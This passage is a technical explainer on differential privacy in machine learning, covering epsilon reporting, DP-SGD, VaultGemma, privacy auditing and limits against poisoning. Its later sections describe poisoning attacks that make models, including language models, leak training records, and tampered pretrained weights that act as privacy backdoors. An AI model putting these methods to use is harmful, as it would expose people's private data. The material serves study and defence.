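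In principle, a developer could use group privacy to close the gap. To hide whether 30% or 31% of 10,000 customers were in debt, the training procedure would have to conceal a change to 100 records. Even if ε covers replacing a record and not only adding or removing one, a guarantee of ε = 1 for the group would require ε = 0.01 per record, which takes so much noise that the model would probably learn very little. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) uses group privacy as a baseline and gets considerably more useful results from a different guarantee. That guarantee makes the output look similar under the particular populations the owner wants to keep indistinguishable, so the owner has to decide in advance which property is secret.

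The 2021 survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* warns that cryptography and secure hardware may also fail against property inference, since they too leave the overall make-up of the training set unchanged. Balle and colleagues note that property inference does not in general compromise the privacy of individuals. It may well, however, expose something the shop wanted to keep from its competitors.

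The guarantee also does not cover model extraction, which targets what the model learned from all the records together. If a competitor trains an imitation only on the answers of a differentially private model, the imitation carries the same guarantee for the original training records, because post-processing cannot weaken it. The copying therefore harms the model's owner, not the patients or customers whose records were used for training.

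### How to read a claimed ε

A company that advertises differential privacy may be offering strong protection or almost none. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025, NIST SP 800-226) is meant to help organisations judge such claims. In announcing it, NIST gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software will make it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, which no useful system can guarantee. Differential privacy rules out every possible inference from a person's record only when ε and δ are both 0, and then the output cannot depend on the data.

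A value of ε means little unless the unit of privacy is stated. An ε of 1 per person is a strong guarantee, but an ε of 1 per email may be a weak one for somebody who has sent thousands. The guarantee also depends on whether "differing by one record" means adding or removing a record, or replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing may weaken to 2ε for replacing. The reader also needs to know whether ε covers every use of the data or just the latest one.

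Two values of ε may not be comparable if their δ values differ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a realistic procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10<sup>−9</sup> can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>. Developers usually choose δ according to the size of the dataset, so such mismatches are likely.

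A single pair of ε and δ can also make a procedure look much less private than it is. The same procedure satisfies the definition for a whole curve of pairs, with a smaller δ at each larger ε, and a single pair is one point on that curve. Gomez and colleagues examined a published use of DP-SGD for classifying images. Based on the stated ε and δ alone, it seemed that an attacker with a false-positive rate of 10% might find 99.95% of members, but the whole curve shows that no such attacker can find more than 61%. So although a pair with ε = 8 guarantees almost no limit on its own, the actual procedure may guarantee a stricter one.

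They propose reporting one number, μ, instead. A procedure has this guarantee if detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether a single measurement came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. The guarantee describes DP-SGD almost exactly and gives meaningful limits at low false-positive rates. A value of μ that allows a true-positive rate of 61% at a false-positive rate of 10% allows only about 6% at 0.1%.

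The limit on what an attacker can gain from a data release can depend heavily on how it is calculated. The US Census Bureau's state-level data from 2020 were released with ε = 10.6 at δ = 10<sup>−10</sup>. Kulynych and colleagues calculated how much the release could improve an attacker's chance of guessing an unknown attribute of a person. The standard calculation from ε and δ allows an improvement of more than 99 percentage points. An intermediate method gives 73, and their own, which uses the whole curve, gives 52. A gain of 52 points is still large, though it is a worst case over everything the attacker might know beforehand.

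Machine learning researchers often call ε up to 1 strong, up to 10 reasonable, and anything higher weak. Bourne and Allison note that the upper two categories rest on common practice and the failure of known attacks, not on a guarantee. NIST gives no universal cut-off in its announcement. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." He added that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

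These guarantees hold only if the software does what the mathematics requires. Near and colleagues list "privacy hazards" that arise when developers put the theory into practice. Dwork and Roth describe one that Mironov discovered in the way computers round decimal numbers. Noise that satisfies differential privacy in theory can, after rounding, produce a result that is possible with one dataset but impossible with its neighbour. Anyone who sees that result can tell which of the two datasets was used, whatever ε the developer claimed.

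## Training with differential privacy and testing the guarantee

One patient can change a hospital's published count by at most 1, so the hospital knows how much noise to add. Nobody can calculate a useful limit of this kind for ordinary neural network training, because a record affects the weights at one step and, through them, every later step. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) instead limits each record's effect at each step, then adds up the privacy lost over all the steps. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) gave the method its present form.

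### One training step

Before training, the developer chooses a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ. Each step then goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch at random, including each record with the same small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any gradient whose norm (its length) exceeds C to length C, keeping its direction.
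4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. Move the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the noisy sum, because a gradient, strictly speaking, points towards a higher loss.
7. Add the privacy lost in this step to a running total.

In symbols, with g<sub>r</sub> for the gradient of record r, ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖ for its norm and z for the noise, the update is

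$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \left( \sum_{r \in B} \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_r \rVert}\right) g_r + z \right)$$

Suppose a batch has three records whose gradients have norms 0.5, 2 and 10, and the clipping threshold C is 1. Clipping leaves the first gradient unchanged, halves the second and scales the third to a tenth of its size, so the norms become 0.5, 1 and 1. If all three gradients point the same way, their sum has norm 12.5 before clipping, and the third record contributes 10 of that. After clipping, the sum has norm 2.5, and removing the third record changes it by only 1. Adding or removing any single record changes the clipped sum by at most 1.

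With σ = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so the noisy sum along the gradients' common direction falls between 1.5 and 3.5 about two-thirds of the time. Someone who sees a value of 1.5 cannot tell whether the record was missing or the noise was negative.

DP-SGD needs each example's gradient separately, whereas ordinary training needs only their sum, which software can compute all at once. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which proposes adding noise to a language model's outputs rather than to the gradients, notes that computing the gradients separately takes much more memory and time than ordinary training.

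### Adding up the privacy lost

The total stays manageable over thousands of steps partly because a given record is absent from most batches and an attacker doesn't know which ones included it. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give a simple formula for the total over T steps:

$$R = T \ln\!\left(1 + q^2\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)\right)$$

R measures privacy loss on a different scale from ε, known as Rényi differential privacy. It also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts from even odds can be right with a probability of at most

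$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{e^{R} - 1}{e^{R} + 3}}$$

which is about 77% at R = 1.

Software called a privacy accountant does a more exact version of this calculation and converts the result to ε and δ. Better accounting can improve a guarantee without changing the training. For a run of 40,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10<sup>−5</sup>, Abadi and co-workers' accountant gave ε = 2.55, compared with 24.22 from the earlier composition theorem.

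The formula assumes that each batch is a fresh random draw. Developers often shuffle the data once per pass and split it into batches instead, because that is easier to program. The true guarantee may then be weaker than the accountant's figure.

### Why small batches drown in noise

The noise in step 5 stays the same size as the batch grows, but the sum of the gradients gets larger. The effect of the noise on learning therefore depends on the noise per record, σ divided by the batch size. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this the noise-batch ratio in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*.

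But a larger batch also includes each record more often, so the developer has to raise σ to keep the same guarantee. The table shows the outcome for an invented case of a million records and 10,000 steps, with σ calculated from the formula above so that R is always 1.

| Batch size | Chance that a given record is in the batch | σ needed | Noise per record (σ ÷ batch size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.33 | 0.0033 |
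| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.00047 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1.2 | 0.00012 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.00010 |

Increasing the batch from 100 to 10,000 records cuts the noise per record by a factor of 27 but takes 100 times the computation. A further tenfold increase in computation cuts the noise by only 17%, because σ must then grow almost as fast as the batch. McKenna and colleagues note that the point of diminishing returns grows roughly in proportion to N√(ε/T), where N is the number of people in the data. More computation therefore helps most when combined with more data or a looser privacy guarantee.

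McKenna and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of computation for private training. They trained versions of the language model BERT with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise and with none, then fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. For the same computation, the best private models were at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary ones, because so much of the computation has to go into large batches. With 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, for instance, the best private model had about 100 million weights, while the rule for ordinary training suggests about 10 billion.

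Adding computation also stops helping private training at some point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly fell beyond about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. By one estimate, a developer who wanted to train a model with a billion weights efficiently would want data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and some 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

### VaultGemma

Google used a refined version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it released in September 2025. Its developers used DP-SGD throughout pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from general text. Developers more commonly apply differential privacy only in later fine-tuning, which leaves the pretraining data unprotected.

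The VaultGemma Team (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they used the same training data as for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. The data consists of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. They cut long documents and packed short ones together to make sequences of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the data. The model therefore trained on about 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 recommended by a common rule for ordinary training. The final loss was within 1% of the scaling laws' prediction.

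The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and the unit of privacy is one sequence. By itself, ε = 2 would allow an attacker starting from even odds to be right 88% of the time about whether a sequence was in the data. The published settings imply a much lower limit of about 51%. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so a given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering any one batch, and the formula for R then gives about 0.002. The stated ε gives a much higher limit because, with such a small δ, it must hold even for extremely rare outcomes.

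However, a sequence is a narrow unit to protect. A long document fills several sequences, some documents appear in the data up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the group privacy rule raises ε from 2 to 14. In *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in a single sequence but can generally state one that appears in many. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together wherever developers can tell which user it came from.

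The next table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 1B is a Google model of the same size, and GPT-2 is the 1.5-billion-weight version of OpenAI's 2019 model. The test names come from Google's model card, and all scores are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (hard school science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 39.8 | 38.3 |
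| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 51.1 | 71.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25 | 39.1 | 47.9 | 61.0 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | – | 49.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 39.8 |

VaultGemma does about as well as GPT-2 overall, which is why Sinha and McKenna estimate that private training lags non-private training by roughly five years. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts, and it barely beats guessing on the hard science questions. Some of the gap between the two models is due to Gemma 3's newer training recipe rather than to privacy.

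The VaultGemma Team also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted both exact copies and continuations that differed by up to 10%. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared reproduced some of its training text. This agrees with the theory, but the test detects only near-verbatim copying, so it would miss a model that leaks a private fact in other words or allows an attacker to infer membership.

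When Google released VaultGemma, it believed the model was the largest open language model pretrained with differential privacy. Nobody appears to have published a larger one since. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still presented VaultGemma as proof that the method works at production scale, and described fine-tuning as the practical use for companies.

### More false statements

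Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that language models trained with differential privacy make things up more often than ordinary models when they lack a fact. Test scores do not measure whether a model says less or makes something up in such cases.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that Wikipedia's editors created after GPT-J's pretraining data ended. They then gave the model a title and had it write the article. A second language model split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. The researchers also scored VaultGemma and other pretrained models this way, without fine-tuning them. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article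 supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma 1B (ε = 2) | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Private fine-tuning scored two to six points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, which had itself gained only four or five points. On the AI articles, the model with ε = 8 did no better than one that had never seen them. The drop at ε = 16 on those articles was not statistically significant, but the other drops were. Five graduate students who checked a sample of 30 AI articles by hand also found the private model less accurate. In the better articles, the source supported 32% of the private model's claims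 and 54% of the ordinary model's.

The losses were larger for private pretraining. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which predates those articles. The closest comparison is Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many weights, so differential privacy may not account for the whole difference between the two models.

Ramesh and colleagues propose that the noise flattens the model's predictions. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the private models spread probability over more tokens, especially at smaller ε. Raising a model's temperature also spreads probability more widely, but it keeps the tokens in the same order. On new material, private training changed the order as well, so wrong tokens could rank above right ones. A toy model of two-word sequences showed the same pattern, producing more false statements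 as the researchers added noise. These results are good evidence that flattening accompanies the errors, but they do not establish that it causes most of them. A developer could miss the problem because the private models often did better on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

In a separate experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, repeating some more often than others. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. They conclude that models with meaningful guarantees will probably not learn facts from sensitive data. That may be too pessimistic for large datasets. Learning depends on the noise per record as well as on ε, and VaultGemma, which was trained with very large batches, learned a good deal about AI products at ε = 2.

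### Fine-tuning on a small dataset

A company or hospital that fine-tunes a model usually has only thousands of records and cannot make its batches very large. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences in this situation, using student essays that contained names and telephone numbers, and medical cases with invented patient identifiers added. DP-SGD reduced memorisation to the level of a model that had never seen the data, but it also removed most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

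They attribute this to clipping, because DP-SGD treats a long gradient the same way whether the record contains a random telephone number or illustrates a real medical pattern that the model has not yet learned. Their own method splits the data in half, trains a reference model on one half, and then penalises the main model whenever it gives a token of the other half a higher probability than the reference does. The penalty therefore applies to a telephone number that occurs in only that half, but not to a pattern that occurs in both. This removed most of the memorisation with little loss of performance.

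However, this defence has no guarantee. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured memorisation with four scores, but did not test attackers who adapt to the defence or attacks that train shadow models, such as LiRA. A hospital that must rule out unknown attacks would still need a proof.

### Why deployments use a large ε

The best private models reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and needed ε of about 8 to exceed 80%, according to a 2022 paper cited in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). Models trained without differential privacy exceed 99%. Many developers accept a weaker guarantee to reduce such losses. NIST gives the example of the 2020 US Census, which used ε = 19.61. (The figure of 10.6 in the previous section was for the state-level data alone.) Since e<sup>19.61</sup> is about 330 million, this ε by itself gives almost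 no guarantee of hiding whether a person's record was included.

The main argument for accepting a large ε is that ε describes a worst case that may never occur. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out that the proof for DP-SGD assumes the attacker can see the model after every training step. Developers rarely release those intermediate models, but theorists have only limited ways to prove a stronger guarantee without this assumption. A user of a deployed language model sees only its outputs. As the previous section explained, a large ε may still prevent the reconstruction of unpredictable data. The full curve of ε and δ also often shows a much stronger guarantee than a single point on it.

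A differential privacy guarantee is valuable because it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but a very large ε removes that protection. The developer then relies on the noise to stop known attacks, as with any other untested heuristic. The noise also still has drawbacks at a very large ε. McKenna and colleagues found that training at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, still behaved more like training at ε = 1 than like ordinary training.

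Whether a large ε is acceptable therefore depends partly on how much a model really leaks, which researchers can try to measure.

### Auditing

A privacy audit turns the limit on membership inference around. If an auditor's attack achieves a certain true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

The proof gives an upper limit on ε and the audit gives a lower limit, so the true value lies between them. If the audit's limit is higher than the proof's, there is an error in the proof or the software. Developers do make such errors, for example by adding too little noise, sampling batches incorrectly or failing to clip gradients properly.

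Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with a canary in the data and 1,000 without it, and the attack answers "member" for 300 of the models trained with the canary and 10 of those trained without it. The rates are 30% and 1%, so with a negligible δ the estimate of ε is ln 30, or 3.4. Both rates could be off by chance, so the auditor uses a lower bound of 27% for the first and an upper bound of 1.8% for the second, and reports with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.7. This would refute a claim of ε = 2 but is compatible with a claim of ε = 8. Even if the attack made no mistakes on these 2,000 models, the auditor could not prove an ε above about 5.6.

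Few developers can afford to train even ten copies of a large model for such a test. Steinke and colleagues found a way to audit with a single training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, for example by its loss. The auditor then guesses that the canaries with the best scores were included and those with the worst were not, and skips the ones in between.

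If training is differentially private with δ = 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1). Because the coin tosses are independent, Steinke and colleagues could prove that many canaries in one run are essentially as informative as one canary in each of many runs. In r guesses, the number of correct ones will, with 95% confidence, be at most

$$r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, r \ln 20}$$

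If an auditor makes 1,000 guesses and gets 880 right, subtracting 39 to allow for luck gives a success rate of at least 84.1%, which implies an ε of at least 1.67. In the paper's test on CIFAR-10, the audit measured an ε of at least 1.8 for a model with a proved ε of 4. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

The choice of canaries affects what an audit can show. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), which covers fine-tuned language models and the synthetic text they generate, describes a trade-off. Very unusual canaries come closest to revealing the worst possible leak. Canaries that resemble the real data reveal less, but may be better for assuring users that records like theirs are safe.

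### The gap between proved and measured leakage

Jayaraman and Evans first measured the leakage of DP-SGD in 2019 and found far less than the theory allowed, which suggested that the proved limit was too high. *Beyond Membership* (2025) traces how later auditors closed much of the gap by giving the attacker more power. In a white-box audit, the attacker sees every intermediate model. In a hidden-state audit, the attacker sees only the final model. In a black-box audit, the attacker can only plant canaries before training and observe how the finished model responds to them. Nasr and colleagues showed in 2021 that a white-box attacker with the worst possible dataset can reach the proved limit.

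According to Modi and colleagues, auditors' estimates have since come within about 30% of the proved ε in many settings, including some where the attacker sees only the final model and the canary is an ordinary planted image. It therefore seems unlikely that a proved ε of 8 means an actual ε of 1 or 2 for DP-SGD in general, though it may for a particular model and a realistic attacker.

Part of the gap in one-run audits came from the audits themselves. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) found that the method of Steinke and co-workers underestimates ε even when bell-curve noise is simply added to a number. One reason is that turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the scores, fit one bell curve to those of canaries that were in the data and another to those of canaries that were not, and calculate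 ε from the two curves. On a CIFAR-10 model with a proved ε of 8, their white-box audit measured 6.7, compared with 3.3 for Steinke's method and 4.7 for a later refinement.

Other audits have overestimated the leakage. Many auditors tried several thresholds for answering "member" and reported the one that gave the highest ε. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, explain that this makes the stated confidence false, because with enough attempts one threshold will give a high ε by chance. The audits they re-examined exceeded the proved limit up to four times as often as their confidence level allowed. After correction, the measured ε fell by 5% to 93%. Auditors can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one part of the results and measuring ε on the rest. Agrawal and colleagues use no threshold, but their figure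 depends on the scores following bell curves.

A low measured ε is harder to interpret than a high one. Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that removes outlying records during training. The filter assesses each record using only the privately trained model, so they could prove that it does not weaken the guarantee. When they audited the filtered models with every kind of planted image, or canary, they could find in the literature, the measured ε was often close to 0, and the models lost very little accuracy. They leave open whether these models leak less than the proof allows or whether current audits miss the leak. Most auditors have tested only standard DP-SGD, so their canaries suit that method, and a filter that removes outliers will tend to remove them.

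## Poisoning that increases leakage, and differential privacy against poisoning

Auditors plant canaries in training data to measure how much a model leaks, but an attacker can plant records to make the model leak more about other people's records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that a handful of planted records can be enough.

### Making the target the tie-breaker

The threat model adds one move to the membership inference game, in which the attacker has to say whether a target record was in the training data. Before training, the attacker may give the challenger a fixed number of their own records to add to the data. The attacker cannot see the other records or interfere with training, and afterwards can only query the finished model.

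The attacker has to make the target's presence in the training data affect the model as much as possible. Planting many copies of the target would reveal nothing, because the model would then be confident about the target whether or not the original was in the data.

This can work perfectly against a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores all its training records and labels a new input by a vote among the *k* stored records most similar to it. Suppose *k* is 5 and the target is a photograph of a ship. The attacker plants four exact copies of the photograph, two labelled "ship" and two labelled "frog", plus a slightly altered copy labelled "frog", and then asks the classifier to label the photograph. If the original is in the data, the five nearest records are the original and its four exact copies, and "ship" wins three votes to two. If the original is absent, the altered copy takes the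 fifth place and "frog" wins three to two. The answer reveals with certainty whether the photograph was in the data, provided no other record is as similar to it as the altered copy. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that for some records an attacker who plants nothing can do no better than chance.

### Eight planted images

Neural networks do not predict by a vote among their training records, so Tramèr and colleagues used a cruder method on them, planting copies of the target that all had the same wrong label. If copies of a ship are labelled as a frog, for example, the model learns that label, and the correctly labelled original becomes an outlier with a large influence. For one photograph of a ship, the models' confidence in the right label was at least 99.98% without poison, whether or not the original was in the training data. With 16 planted copies, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% for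 models trained on the original, and at most 2.4% for the others.

They tested this on 250 random photographs from CIFAR-10, using LiRA to infer membership from models trained on about 25,000 images each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, planting eight copies per target raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59%, and even one copy multiplied it by 1.75. To find half of the members, an attacker had to misclassify 24% of non-members as members without poisoning, but only 0.05% with it.

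Poisoning increased leakage most for typical records. Among the 5% of photographs that were hardest to attack, four planted copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43%. The easiest 5% were mostly outliers. LiRA identified 73% of them without poisoning, and poisoning added little. So having a record that resembles thousands of others does not reliably protect a person whom an attacker singles out.

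Poisoning also saves the attacker the work of training shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, using a single threshold for all records does no better than chance without poison, but it found 43% of members with 16 planted copies per target. This matters most for large language models, because few outsiders could train an imitation of one, but many could publish text that ends up in its training data.

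For language models, Tramèr and colleagues inserted a random six-digit number after a passage of about 500 characters and trained small versions of GPT-2 on this text and some three million tokens of Wikipedia. The attacker planted the same passage 64 times, followed by zeros, so that the model assigned a very high probability to the wrong continuation. This alone reduced the average number of guesses needed to find the secret by a factor of about 3.5. When the attacker could also choose the passage before the secret, and chose an unusual one, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. An attacker might be able to choose the passage by designing the form that people fill in, or by sending the victim a message just before the victim writes down the secret.

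A stronger attacker can increase leakage across all of another party's records at once. Suppose two hospitals train a model together, using cryptography that hides each hospital's records from the other. A dishonest hospital can give all its own records the same label, which turns most of the other hospital's records into outliers. In a CIFAR-10 version of this attack, where the attacker supplied half of the data, the true-positive rate over all of the other party's records rose from 9% to 16%. The cryptography does not prevent this, because the dishonest party follows the protocol and only chooses its input.

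### Secrets the attacker has never seen, and tampered starting models

The attacks on photographs require the attacker to have the target or something that looks like it. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, removed this requirement for secrets in a known format, such as a social security number on a standard form. The attacker plants decoys, which are copies of the form with random numbers in place of the real one, and arranges for training to raise the model's loss on them. Training on the victim's own record lowers the loss on the true number, so the model can fit both only by memorising that number as the one exception among the decoys.

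In federated learning, a dishonest participant can raise the loss directly by moving the weights in the wrong direction before sending them in. An attacker who can only contribute data has to get ordinary training to do nearly the same thing. Al Mamun and colleagues did this by putting a short string of tokens in front of each decoy. They optimised the string on a model with the same architecture as the victim's. With 100 decoys per secret, Llama 2 with seven billion weights gave all 100 secrets a probability above 50%, whereas without the attack it gave them all less than 10%. The small GPT-2 reached 50% for 57 of the 100 secrets. Using 500 or 1,000 decoys weakened the attack, because they pushed the loss around the secret too high. The models trained on their data 20 times, which favours memorisation, so the attack would probably be weaker in pretraining, where a model may see each document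 only a few times.

Other attackers tamper with a pretrained model before the victim fine-tunes it. Companies often download such models and fine-tune them on their own data, and whoever published the model can prepare its weights to leak that data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, built weights that capture individual fine-tuning records, so that an attacker who sees the weights after fine-tuning can reconstruct those records with guaranteed success. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper with the same main title, needed only query access to increase membership leakage from language models and from CLIP, a model that links images with text. *Forget to Flourish* (2024) also assumes only query access, and its attacker prepares the pretrained model with machine unlearning, which other researchers propose as a privacy defence.

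Poisoning can also make membership inference give the wrong answer, for example when someone tests whether a company trained a model on their writing. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) planted text that made membership tests on language models do much worse than random guessing, even when close paraphrases of a training document also counted as members. They also proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to poisoning.

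### Why the privacy guarantee still holds

Differential privacy's guarantee covers every pair of datasets that differ by one record, including pairs in which the attacker wrote most of the other records. In the membership-inference game with poisoning, the two possible datasets both contain the attacker's records and differ only in the target, so the same limit on membership inference applies however many records the attacker plants. With a negligible δ, an attack could not reach a true-positive rate of 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% against any training procedure with ε below about 6.4. The limit also applies when a pretrained model has been tampered with, because the guarantee for fine-tuning holds for any starting weights that do not depend on the fine-tuning data.

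Capping a record's influence less rigorously than differential privacy does is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues capped each record's loss at 1 during training. This largely defeated the attacks that planted several copies of one target, but LiRA without poison remained nearly as successful, and the attacker who supplied half of the data was unaffected. A cap of 0.001 reduced LiRA almost to chance and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, but poisoning still tripled LiRA's success.

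Al Mamun and colleagues claim to have found a way round differential privacy, but their results do not support this. DP-SGD stopped their models from generating the secret number, so they instead ranked candidate numbers by the relative rise in loss when some of the digits were changed. On a small GPT-2, the true number ranked first only when they had added so little noise that ε was infinite, which gives no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it was among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50, and it scored below the average decoy. The ranking uses only the finished model, so it is post-processing, which the differential privacy guarantee covers. With δ = 0 and the secret in a single record, no attack can identify a random nine-digit number at ε = 10 with a probability above about 2 in 100,000. The experiment does show that protection can make a model much worse, as the loss was 4.81 at ε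 = 10, compared with 0.71 at the lowest noise.

Poisoning weakens the case for a large ε, which depends on the worst case being unlikely, because an attacker who can plant records or supply the starting weights can cause that worst case. Feng and Tramèr found that their tampered models allow attacks that come close to the proved limit, and concluded that loose guarantees are unsafe unless the developer trusts the pretrained model. Tramèr and colleagues similarly warn that an audit with typical canaries may underestimate how much a model would leak under a small poisoning attack.

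### How much poison the guarantee can absorb

Differential privacy also limits the effect of poisoned examples on the model's behaviour, but this protection weakens as the attacker adds more. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved this limit in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*.

1. The attacker can change at most *k* training records, by adding, deleting or altering them. The attacker may know all the data and the training algorithm, but not the random noise that training will draw.
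2. Training satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, so changing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, and by at least e<sup>−ε</sup>.
3. By group privacy, changing *k* records therefore multiplies the probability by at most e<sup>kε</sup>, and by at least e<sup>−kε</sup>.
4. A cost measures how far a model is from what the attacker wants, with 0 for a perfect attack. The average cost depends only on the probabilities of the possible models, so it cannot fall below e<sup>−kε</sup> times its value on clean data.

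In symbols, with J for the average cost, D for the clean data and D̃ for the poisoned data,

$$J(\tilde{D}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

If the stated ε covers only adding or removing records, altering a record counts as two changes.

Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector with ε = 1, and training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that approves a certain fraudulent payment. The table shows the highest chance an attacker could achieve by poisoning the data. A second column shows the same limit for an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance on clean data.

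| Poisoned records, at ε = 1 | Largest factor (e<sup>kε</sup>) | Outcome with a 1% chance on clean data | Outcome with a one-in-a-million chance | Lowest possible cost to the attacker, as a share of the clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 2.7 in a million | 37% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 20 in a million | 5% |
| 10 | 22,026 | no useful limit | 2.2% | 0.005% |

The bound becomes useless once *k* reaches ln(1/*p*)/ε, where *p* is the outcome's probability on clean data. At ε = 1, that takes five records for an outcome with a 1% chance and 14 for one with a chance of one in a million. At ε = 8, it takes one and two records, respectively. The theorem also sets a lower bound on how many records an attacker must poison. Cutting the cost to a tenth takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1 and at least three at ε = 1. With a positive δ, Ma and colleagues could prove only a weaker version, which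 doesn't rule out a perfect attack with a finite number of records.

They tested how close an attacker can get to the bound by attacking two simple models, logistic regression and ridge regression, made private by adding noise to the training objective or to the finished weights. The attacker chose which records to alter and then improved the alterations step by step. On data from 310 orthopaedic patients, with ε = 0.1, the attack pushed the model towards classifying ten patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. On data about 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, altering 100 records substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines.

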